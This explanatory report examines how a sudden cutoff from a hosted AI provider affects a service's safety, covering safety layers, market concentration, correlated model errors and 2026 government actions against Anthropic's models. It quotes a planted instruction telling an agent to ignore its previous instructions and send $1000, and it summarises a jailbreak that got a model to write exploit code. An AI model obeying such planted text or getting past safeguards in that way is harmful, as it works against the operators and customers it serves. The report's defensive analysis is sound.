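# Sudden loss of a frontier AI provider and what it does to safety

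## What an organisation loses when it loses its model provider

Many organisations build services on artificial intelligence (AI) models that run on another company's computers. The company that runs the model and sells access to it over the internet is the provider, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Customers can reach most frontier models, the most capable available at a given time, only in this way. They avoid the cost of training a model and buying the machines to run it, but a government order, a contract dispute or a technical fault can end their access within hours. A cutoff is an involuntary loss of access with little or no notice.

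A cutoff first stops the service. The organisation can often restore it quickly by sending its requests to a substitute model. It is harder to tell whether the service is still safe, since a substitute can answer every customer fluently and still be manipulated by prompts that the old model resisted.

### How an organisation uses a hosted model

Suppose an online shop runs a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. An agent is a system in which a language model carries out a task in several steps and takes actions, whereas a chatbot only produces text. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses a refund agent as one of its examples and divides any agent into a model, tools and instructions.

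When a customer writes in, the shop's software sends the provider a request containing the conversation so far, the system prompt and descriptions of the available tools. The system prompt holds the shop's standing instructions to the model, which might include a rule to refund only orders less than thirty days old. The tools are functions that the model may call on, such as one that looks up an order and one that pays out a refund. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never runs anything itself. It sends back a structured message that names a tool and the details to use, the shop's code performs the operation, and a new request carries the result to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply. (Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers.) The shop's code therefore pays out refunds based on the decisions of a model that the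 shop has never possessed.

An organisation that uses a hosted model holds only the model's identifier, which it puts into each request. The provider keeps the weights, the numbers that training produced and that determine the model's behaviour. A programmer can keep running an old version of a software library for years, but Kim (2026) points out in *When the Model Retires* that every request to a hosted model fails from its shutdown date. According to its *Model deprecations*, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of models it retires, but it keeps them itself. Customers who pay for fine-tuning (extra training on their own examples) are no better off. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, they can use a fine-tuned model only as long as its base model is available.

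The exception is the open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes open-weight models from hosted ones by who controls changes to the model. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines decides when the model changes, whereas a provider's customer calls an identifier and the provider decides which model it refers to.

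### The safety properties and the six layers beneath them

Four safety properties matter for a service like this. The agent should refuse harmful requests, such as a customer's request for help writing threats to a courier. It should keep to the operator's limits, declining a refund on day forty even if the customer pleads. It should resist planted instructions, which are commands that an outsider slips into the text the model reads. OpenAI's guide gives the example of a message that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and send $1000 to the writer's account. Finally, the agent should report results honestly, so it should not tell a customer that the money is on its way when the payment tool has returned an error.

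These properties rest on six layers. The deepest is the model's training, which disposes it to refuse some things and to rank the shop's instructions above a customer's. The second is the provider's own safeguards around the model: usage rules, monitoring, and classifiers, which are programs that sort text into acceptable and unacceptable. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes classifiers that decline requests in areas such as cyberattacks and dangerous biology. Anthropic sets these for each model individually, and it equips Claude Fable 5 with them but supplies the related Claude Mythos 5 without them. A provider can also change this second layer without retraining the model. Facchini records that Anthropic redeployed Fable 5 on 1 July 2026 with a new safety filter and the same weights.

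The remaining four layers belong to the organisation: the system prompt, guardrails, routing software and the people who check the work. Guardrails are separate checks that flag or block what goes into the model or comes out of it. In OpenAI's example, a customer's message passes through a relevance check, a safety classifier, a moderation service and simple rules, such as a length limit and a list of forbidden terms, before the agent may call the refund function. Routing software decides which model receives each request and may switch to a second model when the first does not answer. It is a safety layer because the choice of model determines which training and safeguards apply to a customer's request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* shows how a developer can make an agent pause before a sensitive action, such as cancelling an order, until somebody approves it, and OpenAI's guide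 recommends human oversight for large refunds.

A cutoff affects these layers differently. Some protections are lost entirely, including the provider's classifiers and monitoring and anything the organisation stored on the provider's servers. OpenAI used to let customers store their prompts and test suites on its platform, and it gave about six months' notice that both services would shut down on 30 November 2026. A customer who lost such services overnight, with no copies elsewhere, would lose both its instructions and its means of testing a replacement. The classifiers that check the refund agent in OpenAI's diagram are small OpenAI models, and the moderation service is also OpenAI's, so a shop that followed the diagram and then lost its OpenAI account would lose the agent and most of its guardrails at the same time.

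If an organisation moves to a second provider, that provider's training and safeguards replace the first provider's, so the new model will refuse different requests. If it instead runs an open-weight model on its own machines, it gets a model with different training and loses provider safeguards altogether.

The shop keeps the system prompt (if it has the text), any guardrails that run independently of the lost provider, the router and the staff. None of these layers reports an error, but the shop fitted them to the old model. It may have added a stern sentence to the prompt because the old model approved too many late returns, and a stricter substitute may refuse every refund because of that sentence. Reviewers who have learned where the old model makes mistakes will look in the same places. The consultancy Control Risks argues that customers depend more deeply on AI models than on cloud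 computing because they build prompts, evaluations and fine-tuning around one model's quirks. The firm sells advice on such risks and offers no measurements, but the mechanism is plausible.

Anthropic offers a built-in fallback that passes a request to another of its models, but only when a safety classifier refuses the request. If the first model is overloaded or its server fails, the customer gets the error back unchanged. Despite its name, the feature does not protect an organisation against outages.

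### Kinds of cutoff

An organisation can lose access in several ways, which differ in how much warning it gets, how long the loss lasts and whether it can still use the provider's other models.

| Kind of loss | Notice | Duration | The provider's other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outage | None | Until the provider repairs the fault | May be up or down |
| Retirement | Usually weeks or months | Permanent | Available |
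| Commercial cutoff | From none to some weeks | Until the parties settle, or permanent | May go too, if the whole account closes |
| Government order | Possibly none | Until the government lifts or changes it | Depends on the order |
| Provider failure | Unpredictable | Permanent, unless a successor takes over the service | Lost |

Retirement, a provider's scheduled shutdown of a model version, is the mildest of these and is not meant to cut customers off. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three months for specialised variants, but preview models may get as little as two weeks. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google states no minimum for its stable versions, according to Facchini's October 2026 comparison of six companies' public documents.

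These promises are weaker than they look. Facchini found that none of the six contracts guarantees a stable model or notice of changes to it. The notice periods appear in documentation, which the provider can edit. In the two cases where Facchini could compare the stated period with actual practice, Mistral and OpenAI each gave three months' notice instead of six. The comparison covers only public terms, and large customers may have negotiated better ones. Providers also make an exception for emergencies, when a retirement is effectively a cutoff. OpenAI's minimum periods do not apply where safety or compliance requires a faster timeline, and in August 2026 it promised customers in that situation only "as much notice as reasonably possible". Microsoft, which sells access to models through its Azure cloud service, reserves the right to an emergency retirement if a model turns out to have security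 or compliance problems.

A commercial cutoff targets a customer rather than a model. ConductAtlas, a site that collects companies' terms of service, reproduces a clause that lets Anthropic suspend access to any or all of its services if the law forbids it to serve the customer, or if it believes that the services are under attack or that the customer is breaking its rules.

A government can also cut off a model for every customer. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown of two models for all customers on the day the order arrived, with its other models unaffected. Provider failure, in which the company collapses or leaves the business, is the most complete loss. According to Facchini, even Anthropic's commitment to preserve old model weights lasts only as long as the company does.

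An organisation that can move to a sibling of its old model may have a better chance of familiar behaviour than one that must change company overnight. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found that refusal habits varied less within a model family than between families, across several generations. They had few generations to compare, and the statistical support is thin.

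### Why abruptness matters

A shop may end up with the same substitute model after a retirement with six months' notice as after a government order with none, but notice gives it time to test the substitute first. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through both the old and new models and compare the outputs before they switch. Microsoft commits to a period of overlap between a retiring model and its replacement so that customers can do this. To test its refund agent, the shop would collect cases such as late returns, planted instructions and failed payments, run them through each model, and count the wrong refunds, wrong refusals and false assurances. This is a regression test, a fixed set of cases that engineers rerun after every change to find what has become worse.

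The procedure requires access to the old model. After a cutoff, the organisation can test the substitute, but it has nothing to compare the results with unless it saved the old model's results, and it must test while customers wait. Advance notice makes careful testing possible but doesn't guarantee it. Kim found that few open-source projects mention any test suite when they change models. The organisation also can't apply what it proved about the old model to the substitute because, as Facchini argues, an audit describes the model in use on a particular date.

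A substitute model can be safer than the one it replaces. Al Hasan and Biswas measured each model's over-refusal rate, the share of harmless requests it refuses, and its harmful-compliance rate, the share of toxic requests that draw an unsafe answer. Across the 21 models the two rates had almost no correlation (r = −0.03), so how often a model refused harmless requests did not predict how often it gave unsafe answers to toxic ones. On one set of test prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of toxic ones. An organisation that replaced it with Qwen-2.5-7B would have done better on both counts, at 0.80% and 0.16%. Customers might well have welcomed a switch to DeepSeek-R1-7B, which refused only 0.26% of harmless requests, but it gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of toxic ones.

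These models are small and far from the frontier, and the two AI judges that graded the answers disagreed considerably about which were harmful, so the exact figures should not carry much weight. The independence of the two errors is more useful, and a test of four newer models points the same way. *DeflectBench* (2026), which measures how readily models write fallacious arguments on request, found that Claude and GPT tended to refuse the same prompts (r = 0.68). No other pair showed a correlation above 0.13 in either direction, partly because the other two models hardly refused anything.

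After a switch, the organisation has to measure whether its service has improved or worsened, and it has to choose the measure carefully. Facchini had language models decide whether to invest in start-ups, and how much, keeping the pitch the same and changing only the founder's name and university. Among founders who got money, DeepSeek's older model gave graduates of elite universities about €30,400 more than others. With its successor, tested a year later, that gap was about €9,400. A fund that had audited only the amounts, because that was where the old model's bias lay, would have recorded an improvement, even though the gap in the chance of getting any money had grown from 7 percentage points to 33.

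## How dependence concentrates on a few providers

An organisation that loses its AI provider has to choose a substitute from those that remain, and most business spending goes to two or three providers. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025) estimated for the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures that Anthropic received 40% of what businesses spent on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. They asked 495 decision-makers at US companies how they divided their work among models, weighted the answers by scale, and checked the results against published accounts. By September 2026, the shares had moved to 55%, 31% and 9%, according to Menlo Ventures (2026).

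Economists summarise such shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of every company's percentage share. Squaring makes one large company count for more than several small ones with the same total, and a monopoly scores 10,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1* treats any market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. That line comes from the 2023 merger guidelines, which the second Trump administration kept, according to The Global Legal Post. Menlo's shares give:

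- late 2025: 40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770
- September 2026: 55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067

The smaller companies barely change the score. Even if a single firm held the whole remaining 12% in 2025, it would add only 144 points, and the remaining 5% in 2026 could add at most 25. A market of about two and a half equal-sized companies would score 4,067. Regulators use the 1,800 threshold to judge mergers, and there is no merger here, so it serves only as a comparison.

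Menlo invests in Anthropic, which its survey ranks first. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 executives of very large companies, puts OpenAI first, with about 56% of spending. That survey was for the venture-capital firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI. The results must differ partly because a16z left out start-ups, including the AI coding companies that buy heavily from Anthropic. The index passes 1,800 whichever survey is right. Any company with more than about 42.4% of a market takes it past that level alone, and a 56% share adds 3,136.

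Payment records avoid the problem of relying on executives' answers. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) uses data from Ramp, a company that handles business spending. In October 2026, 44.8% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic, 40.6% paid OpenAI and 6.3% paid SpaceXAI. These figures overlap because one business can pay several providers, so they can't be used in the index, but the same two providers lead. Kharazian also found that 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue. Most of that 1% are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, and engineering teams account for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. Shares of spending therefore mostly reflect where a small group of heavy users buys coding help. A clinic with a modest monthly bill barely affects them, though it may be more exposed to a cutoff than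 a software company.

### Why shares by volume look different

The ranking changes when usage is measured in tokens, the word fragments providers use to measure text. OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. In the week to 22 November 2026, it handled 210 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Six of its nine busiest models were Chinese, and they processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total. The other three were American and processed 19 trillion, or 9%. Two DeepSeek models alone handled about 38%.

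Menlo found that open-weight models had 19% of usage but 4% of spending. Price explains much of the gap. Open-weight models cost businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones about $0.70, according to 岳's (2026) account of Menlo's survey, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*. At those prices, if businesses used 100 million tokens, the 19 million from open models would cost $2.47 and the 81 million from closed models would cost $56.70, so open models would make up 4.2% of the bill. Some usage on OpenRouter is free, and its *LLM Rankings* includes a free version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the ten most used models.

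The ranking by spending on OpenRouter is therefore much closer to Menlo's. In software implementation, the largest category of spending there, Claude Opus 5.5 took 22% and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro 10.1%, according to 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026). In *The AI ‘death zone’ is here* (2026), the investor Minevich put Anthropic at about 12% of the platform's tokens and roughly half of its spending in August. But on 30 November, Google's models drew more spending there than Anthropic's for the first time in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026).

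OpenRouter's customers are also an unusual group. Its figures leave out everything customers buy directly from a provider or through a cloud company, or run on their own machines. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* (2026) found that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI use a routing platform.

Spending is probably a better guide than volume to the damage a cutoff would do, because it reflects work for which customers paid extra when a cheaper model was available. Volume overstates dependence on DeepSeek in particular, whose models Menlo counts as open, because a developer who loses one host of an open-weight model can often rent the same model from another.

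### Hidden dependence

Many organisations depend on a model provider they have never dealt with directly. Tully and colleagues found that businesses bought 76% of their AI applications ready-made in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier. The online shop with the refund agent might rent that agent from a helpdesk software company, which pays a model provider for each request. If the provider cuts off the helpdesk company, the shop loses its agent and someone else picks the substitute. The shop's accounting assistant and fraud checker may use the same model, and the shop couldn't tell from its invoices.

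Wang and colleagues found that the world's 2,000 largest companies get much of their AI through Microsoft or other established software firms, and that 65% of the companies surveyed prefer such suppliers when they have the choice. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 46% said they only partly understood the AI they used, while 34% said they understood it completely. The regulators attributed the partial understanding mainly to the use of models from outside suppliers.

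Competing AI providers also share machines. Microsoft's Azure cloud sells both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, so a customer who buys both through Azure uses one account and one login system for them. EconoTimes reports that Google, which runs a large cloud of its own, has a deal with SpaceX for about 110,000 Nvidia processors until June 2029. SpaceX's AI division sells models that compete with Google's.

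Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which received 95% of the spending in Menlo's latest survey, are all American companies, so one government can restrict access to all three. The order that closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 was a letter from the US Commerce Secretary. It barred access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Control Risks. A German company that moved from Anthropic to OpenAI would still need the same government's consent. If it moved to Chinese models, it would instead depend on Beijing or on Washington's tolerance of Chinese software, a tolerance Minevich expects to shrink.

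### Two suppliers, one point of failure

Most companies that buy AI already use more than one provider. In the a16z survey, 81% had three or more model families in testing or production. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reported in May that 52% of customers of Anthropic or OpenAI used both. Kharazian's October figures imply a similar overlap. 56.8% of businesses paid for AI of any kind, and the two companies' combined shares exceed that by 28.6 percentage points, so at least 28.6% of businesses must have paid both.

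Using more than one provider often doesn't give a company a backup, because companies tend to give different models different jobs. Wang and colleagues found OpenAI ahead in chatbots and customer support and Anthropic ahead in software development and data analysis. A company that uses GPT to answer customers and Claude to write code has no backup for either task.

Even a real backup provider helps only to the extent that its failures are independent of the first provider's, and the contract with it doesn't show whether they are. Suppose each of two providers is unavailable 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time, or about 53 minutes a year. If half of each provider's downtime comes from a cloud they share, both are down at least 0.5% of the time, or nearly 44 hours a year.

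Sources disagree about how easily customers can switch providers. Ramp describes switching costs as low and cites a finding that 43% of Anthropic's customers came from another AI supplier, whereas Wang and colleagues think the costs are rising. They may mean different kinds of switching. Starting a second subscription takes minutes, while Control Risks compares moving a service in production to changing cloud providers.

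### When everyone switches at once

Other providers have plenty of capacity for a single customer that leaves its provider. But a cutoff forces all of a provider's customers to leave in the same hour, and market shares before the cutoff indicate where they will go.

If Anthropic's entire service disappeared overnight and its customers moved to the other providers in proportion to Menlo's 2026 shares, companies with 45% of the market would have to take on the other 55%. Each would face about 2.2 times its usual demand. OpenAI's share would rise from 31% to 69% and Google's from 9% to 20%, and the concentration index would climb from about 4,070 to more than 5,100. These shares measure spending, which is a poor proxy for computing load because prices differ so much, and some customers would choose cheap open-weight models instead. Even so, no provider is likely to keep more than half of its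 machines idle in case a competitor fails.

Demand then exceeds capacity. Providers can slow their replies, cap each customer's requests, or serve long-standing customers first. Software that gets no answer commonly tries again, which adds to the overload. People might give up and try later, but an agent can keep sending requests after its user has left, and agents now generate 80% of all tokens on OpenRouter, according to Menlo Ventures. If the favourite substitute turns customers away, they move on to their second or third choice, often a model they have tested less or not at all.

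Customers who find a replacement for the lost provider end up on the same one or two models. A planted instruction that defeats the most popular substitute then works against a shop, its bank and its courier, all of which used to run on something else or had fitted their guardrails to another model. This benefits attackers, because one working trick reaches more targets.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus: Artificial intelligence in the financial system* (2025) that reliance on a small number of AI providers could create systemic risk if one of them were disrupted, especially where customers could not move quickly to another. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national regulators, used generative AI's supply chain as a case study in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in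 the Financial Sector* (2025). It found that authorities were still at an early stage in monitoring such dependence and lacked good data on it. Neither report measures the risk, and no regulator has published an estimate of how much spare capacity the leading providers hold.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where planting a single crop can let one disease destroy a whole field. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that a shared algorithm can do harm even when it is working normally.

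In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire from the same pool of applicants. Each can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator, who makes mistakes independently, or with a common algorithm that is more accurate than either human. If both choose the algorithm, they get the same list with the same mistakes, and whichever firm hires second takes the next person on it. Its own evaluator might have spotted someone the algorithm underrated. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that under some conditions each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, yet the two together hire worse people than if both had kept their human evaluators.

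The theorem depends on firms competing for the same applicants, whereas a shop that wrongly refuses a refund doesn't use up anything another shop needs. The mechanism still applies to a cutoff. Each organisation can sensibly choose the best available substitute, and their services can still all go wrong on the same cases.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani and colleagues proposed a measure of shared failure that compares how often every system fails the same person with how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. For example, if three shops use agents that each wrongly turn away 10% of customers, and their errors are independent, all three will turn away one customer in a thousand. If the agents run on one model and make identical errors, all three will turn away one in ten, a hundred times as many. In the paper's experiments, systems that shared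 training data reliably failed the same people more often. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, which depended on how developers had adapted it. Different prompts and fine-tuning may therefore restore some variety among the systems used by one provider's customers, but customers can't rely on this.

Using models from different providers also doesn't guarantee that they will make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared more than 350 models and found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. This is a problem for an organisation that keeps two frontier models so that one can check the other. Claude and GPT also tended to refuse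 the same prompts in *DeflectBench*, which is similar evidence from a much narrower task.

### The case for a few large providers

Concentration may also help safety. Building a classifier for dangerous biology requests requires scarce specialists and costs about the same for a thousand customers as for a million. A provider with many customers can learn from an attack on one and block it for the rest. When Anthropic put a new safety filter on Fable 5 in July 2026, its customers did not have to install anything. More than a third of the large companies in the a16z survey now prefer closed models, partly for data security. A market with more models would also contain more unsafe ones, since models differ as widely in safety as those that Al Hasan and Biswas tested.

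When many organisations depend on one provider, their services may fail less often but are more likely to fail together. Suppose a hundred shops each have an agent that misbehaves on one day in a hundred. If the agents are independent, on most days none, one or two of them misbehave. If they all share a single fault, they all misbehave on the same day, on average once every hundred days. In both cases the average is one misbehaving agent a day. A good central safety team might halve that average, and for mistaken refunds that is probably worth an occasional bad day. The case for sharing a provider is weaker where organisations rely on one another in an emergency, as hospitals in one region do, because a hundred simultaneous failures can do far more than a hundred times the harm of one.

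The case for large providers also depends on the provider remaining available. If it is cut off, every customer loses the central team's protection on the same day, and the customers who relied on that team most are likely to have built few safeguards of their own.

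## AI supply cutoffs from 2023 to 2026

The fastest large cutoff so far came in June 2026, when Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every customer within hours of a government order. It is one of nine episodes since 2023 in which a government or a provider cut off users' access to AI models or announced that it would. The reasons ranged from privacy law to a dispute over weapons.

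### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend software against attack. Anthropic received the US government's order on Friday 12 June at 5:21pm in Washington (11:21pm in Berlin).

The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Americans lost access too. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), this was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that establish who their users are. A provider with such controls could have complied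 without cutting off its domestic customers.

The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the administration feared hostile actors could do the same. If they could, the harm could be serious, since Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts.

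Anthropic objected to both the evidence and the procedure. It said that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that the jailbreak unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range of cyberattack skills. It repeated the work with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, which found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic argued that if governments recalled models on such grounds, no provider could release a new one. The letter it received gave no details of the security concern. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but it wants a transparent process set out in law.

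If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did not keep this capability from anyone, because the models customers fell back on already had it. The suspension could still have prevented something worse if the same method had unlocked capabilities that only the new models had. Anthropic found no sign of that, but it ran the tests itself and had a commercial interest in the result. It reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also examined the safeguards and judged them extraordinarily strong.

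Outside commentators were divided. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, quotes Dean Ball, a policy expert who briefly served in the Trump administration, calling the order "cartoonish". The security researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had invited the order by describing its product as a munition in its publicity.

Anthropic's other models stayed online, so the obvious substitute was Opus 4.8, which many customers had presumably been using until that week. Few organisations can have rewritten their system prompts or adjusted their guardrails for Fable 5 in three days, so going back was much easier than leaving a model after building a service around it for a year. The episode is therefore better evidence of how quickly access can vanish than of what happens to a service afterwards. The Mythos 5 partners probably had a harder time, since they had joined a restricted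 programme to get abilities that were unavailable in the general models.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a first group, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. It had been unavailable for about six times as long as it had been on sale. Customers who bought it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait until Anthropic could re-enable it there.

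Fable 5 returned with a stricter classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also began drafting a common scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could find it. No such scale existed in June, so the two sides had no agreed level of severity at which a government should recall a model.

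### The removal of Claude from US agencies

The administration had already clashed with Anthropic that winter. The company's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to accept it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with up to six months to do so.

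The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on government systems. Hegseth made the determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days. The designation also affected contractors, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of military contracts (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Lockheed Martin, which makes military aircraft and missiles, said it would look to other providers and expected minimal impact because it did not depend on any single one.

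Anthropic was willing to keep serving its customers, and Amodei offered to help with a smooth transition. The agencies lost Claude because the head of their own government forbade its use. Six months' notice is generous by industry standards, about as long as OpenAI promises before it retires a generally available model, but many agencies didn't use that time.

Thousands of State Department employees use an internal chatbot called StateChat to summarise, draft and translate documents. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat*, the department moved it from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 within about two weeks of the president's directive. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, one week after the announcement, to move them to another approved model.

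GPT-4.1 was the older of the two, and the switch moved the chatbot's training data cutoff back from June 2025 to May 2024. Data that end in May 2024 can't include the result of that year's presidential election or the fall of Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria in December. If a diplomat asked about Syria and the software around the model supplied no recent documents, the answer could describe a government that no longer existed, and do so as fluently as the answers the diplomat was used to.

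A person with direct knowledge of StateChat told the news site FedScoop that the directive showed the department was right to build the tool on several models. That design probably kept the chatbot running, but it did not guarantee that the replacement would be a recent model, because the department could only switch to models the government had already approved.

At the Treasury, about 100 engineers had been writing software with Anthropic's products. They moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini and began trying out Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI. A spokesman said that "migration to alternatives has proceeded easily", according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*. There is little reason to doubt that the switch was easy, since a programmer can start using a second coding assistant in an afternoon and can read and run its code before relying on it. But the spokesman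 did not claim to know whether the new tools introduced more security flaws than the old one, and it was too early to tell, because he was speaking within days of the ban.

Other agencies relied less on Claude. The Office of Personnel Management, which was still only testing it, stopped using it shortly after the president's announcement. NASA was piloting one chatbot and preparing another, both on the older Claude Sonnet 3.5, and said it would meet the six-month deadline. The Department of Health and Human Services cut off its staff's access immediately and afterwards told its divisions to identify which of their other systems depended on Anthropic.

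Those dependencies were hard to find. FedScoop reviewed the lists of AI uses that 20 agencies had published for 2025 and found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half of them, which it considered almost certainly an undercount. The Treasury's list did not mention Claude, despite the hundred engineers. The Department of Veterans Affairs investigated possible cyberattacks with software from Andesite AI that reached Claude through Amazon's cloud, so an official searching for contracts with Anthropic would have missed it.

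### The Pentagon's transition

The military took much longer because Claude was part of intelligence systems already in use. One was Maven, a data platform run by the software company Palantir, where Claude helped analysts sort and interpret intelligence. On the day of the president's directive, OpenAI announced a deal to replace Anthropic in classified settings, on terms it later had to amend.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move off Anthropic's tools, according to MeriTalk. On 10 September he said that the move was about 90% complete and that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). By then ChatGPT and Grok had joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, the department's AI portal for unclassified work. On 5 October the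 BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

The 180 days in the March order ran out on 2 September, but MeriTalk gives 29 September as the deadline for the military and its contractors to finish replacing Claude. According to 정 (2026), in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, the Pentagon had planned to finish by the end of August and overran because Claude was built into so many systems. Whichever date is right, one of the best-funded organisations in the world needed at least six months to replace a single supplier, and it could still use that supplier's models during that time.

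Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the dispute. He also said that the transition had "been great" and that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT a lot better than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. Michael was not a neutral judge, since he had publicly attacked Anthropic. Even if he reported users' views fairly, their preferences and a model's speed are poor guides to safety. A model can seem faster and more helpful because it questions fewer requests and hedges fewer conclusions, both of which may cause harm in intelligence work.

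One official with access to GenAI.mil was less positive, telling Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a personal Claude subscription. The official attributed the difference to the portal, which could not run agents or work inside an inbox. The comparison therefore shows how much a substitute's usefulness depends on the software around it, but little about the models themselves.

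### Two courts, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws, and challenges under each law go to a different court. The lawsuits ended with opposite results.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures provisionally in March and permanently on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated unlawfully against Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company due process. She rejected the government's argument that Anthropic might keep backdoor access to models already running in national security systems, finding that it had no such access and that its technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. She also noted that Hegseth had proposed compelling Anthropic to supply its technology only days before he labelled the company a threat. According to MeriTalk, she struck down the orders of eight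 other agencies to stop using Claude, including the State Department and the Treasury. She ruled for the government on five more agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had made a final decision.

The ruling left the second designation in place and did not require anybody to buy Claude. A week later, Michael declared that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the department and the defence industry, according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., agreed by two votes to one, holding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that Claude's continued presence in its systems, or in its contractors' work on them, was a national security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court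 upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reported that the company was weighing its options.

The two decisions can stand together because they concern different legal powers. The eight civilian agencies may use Claude again, while the Pentagon and its contractors may not use it in military systems. Anthropic still wanted the civilian business, and in September it extended its offer of Claude to federal agencies at $1 per user until 31 October (Will, 2026, *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*). In six months the State Department's legal position went from a ban to a provisional injunction to a permanent ruling against the ban, a sequence that an agency's technical staff could hardly have planned for. The department had replaced StateChat's model before the first judge ruled.

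### Commercial cutoffs

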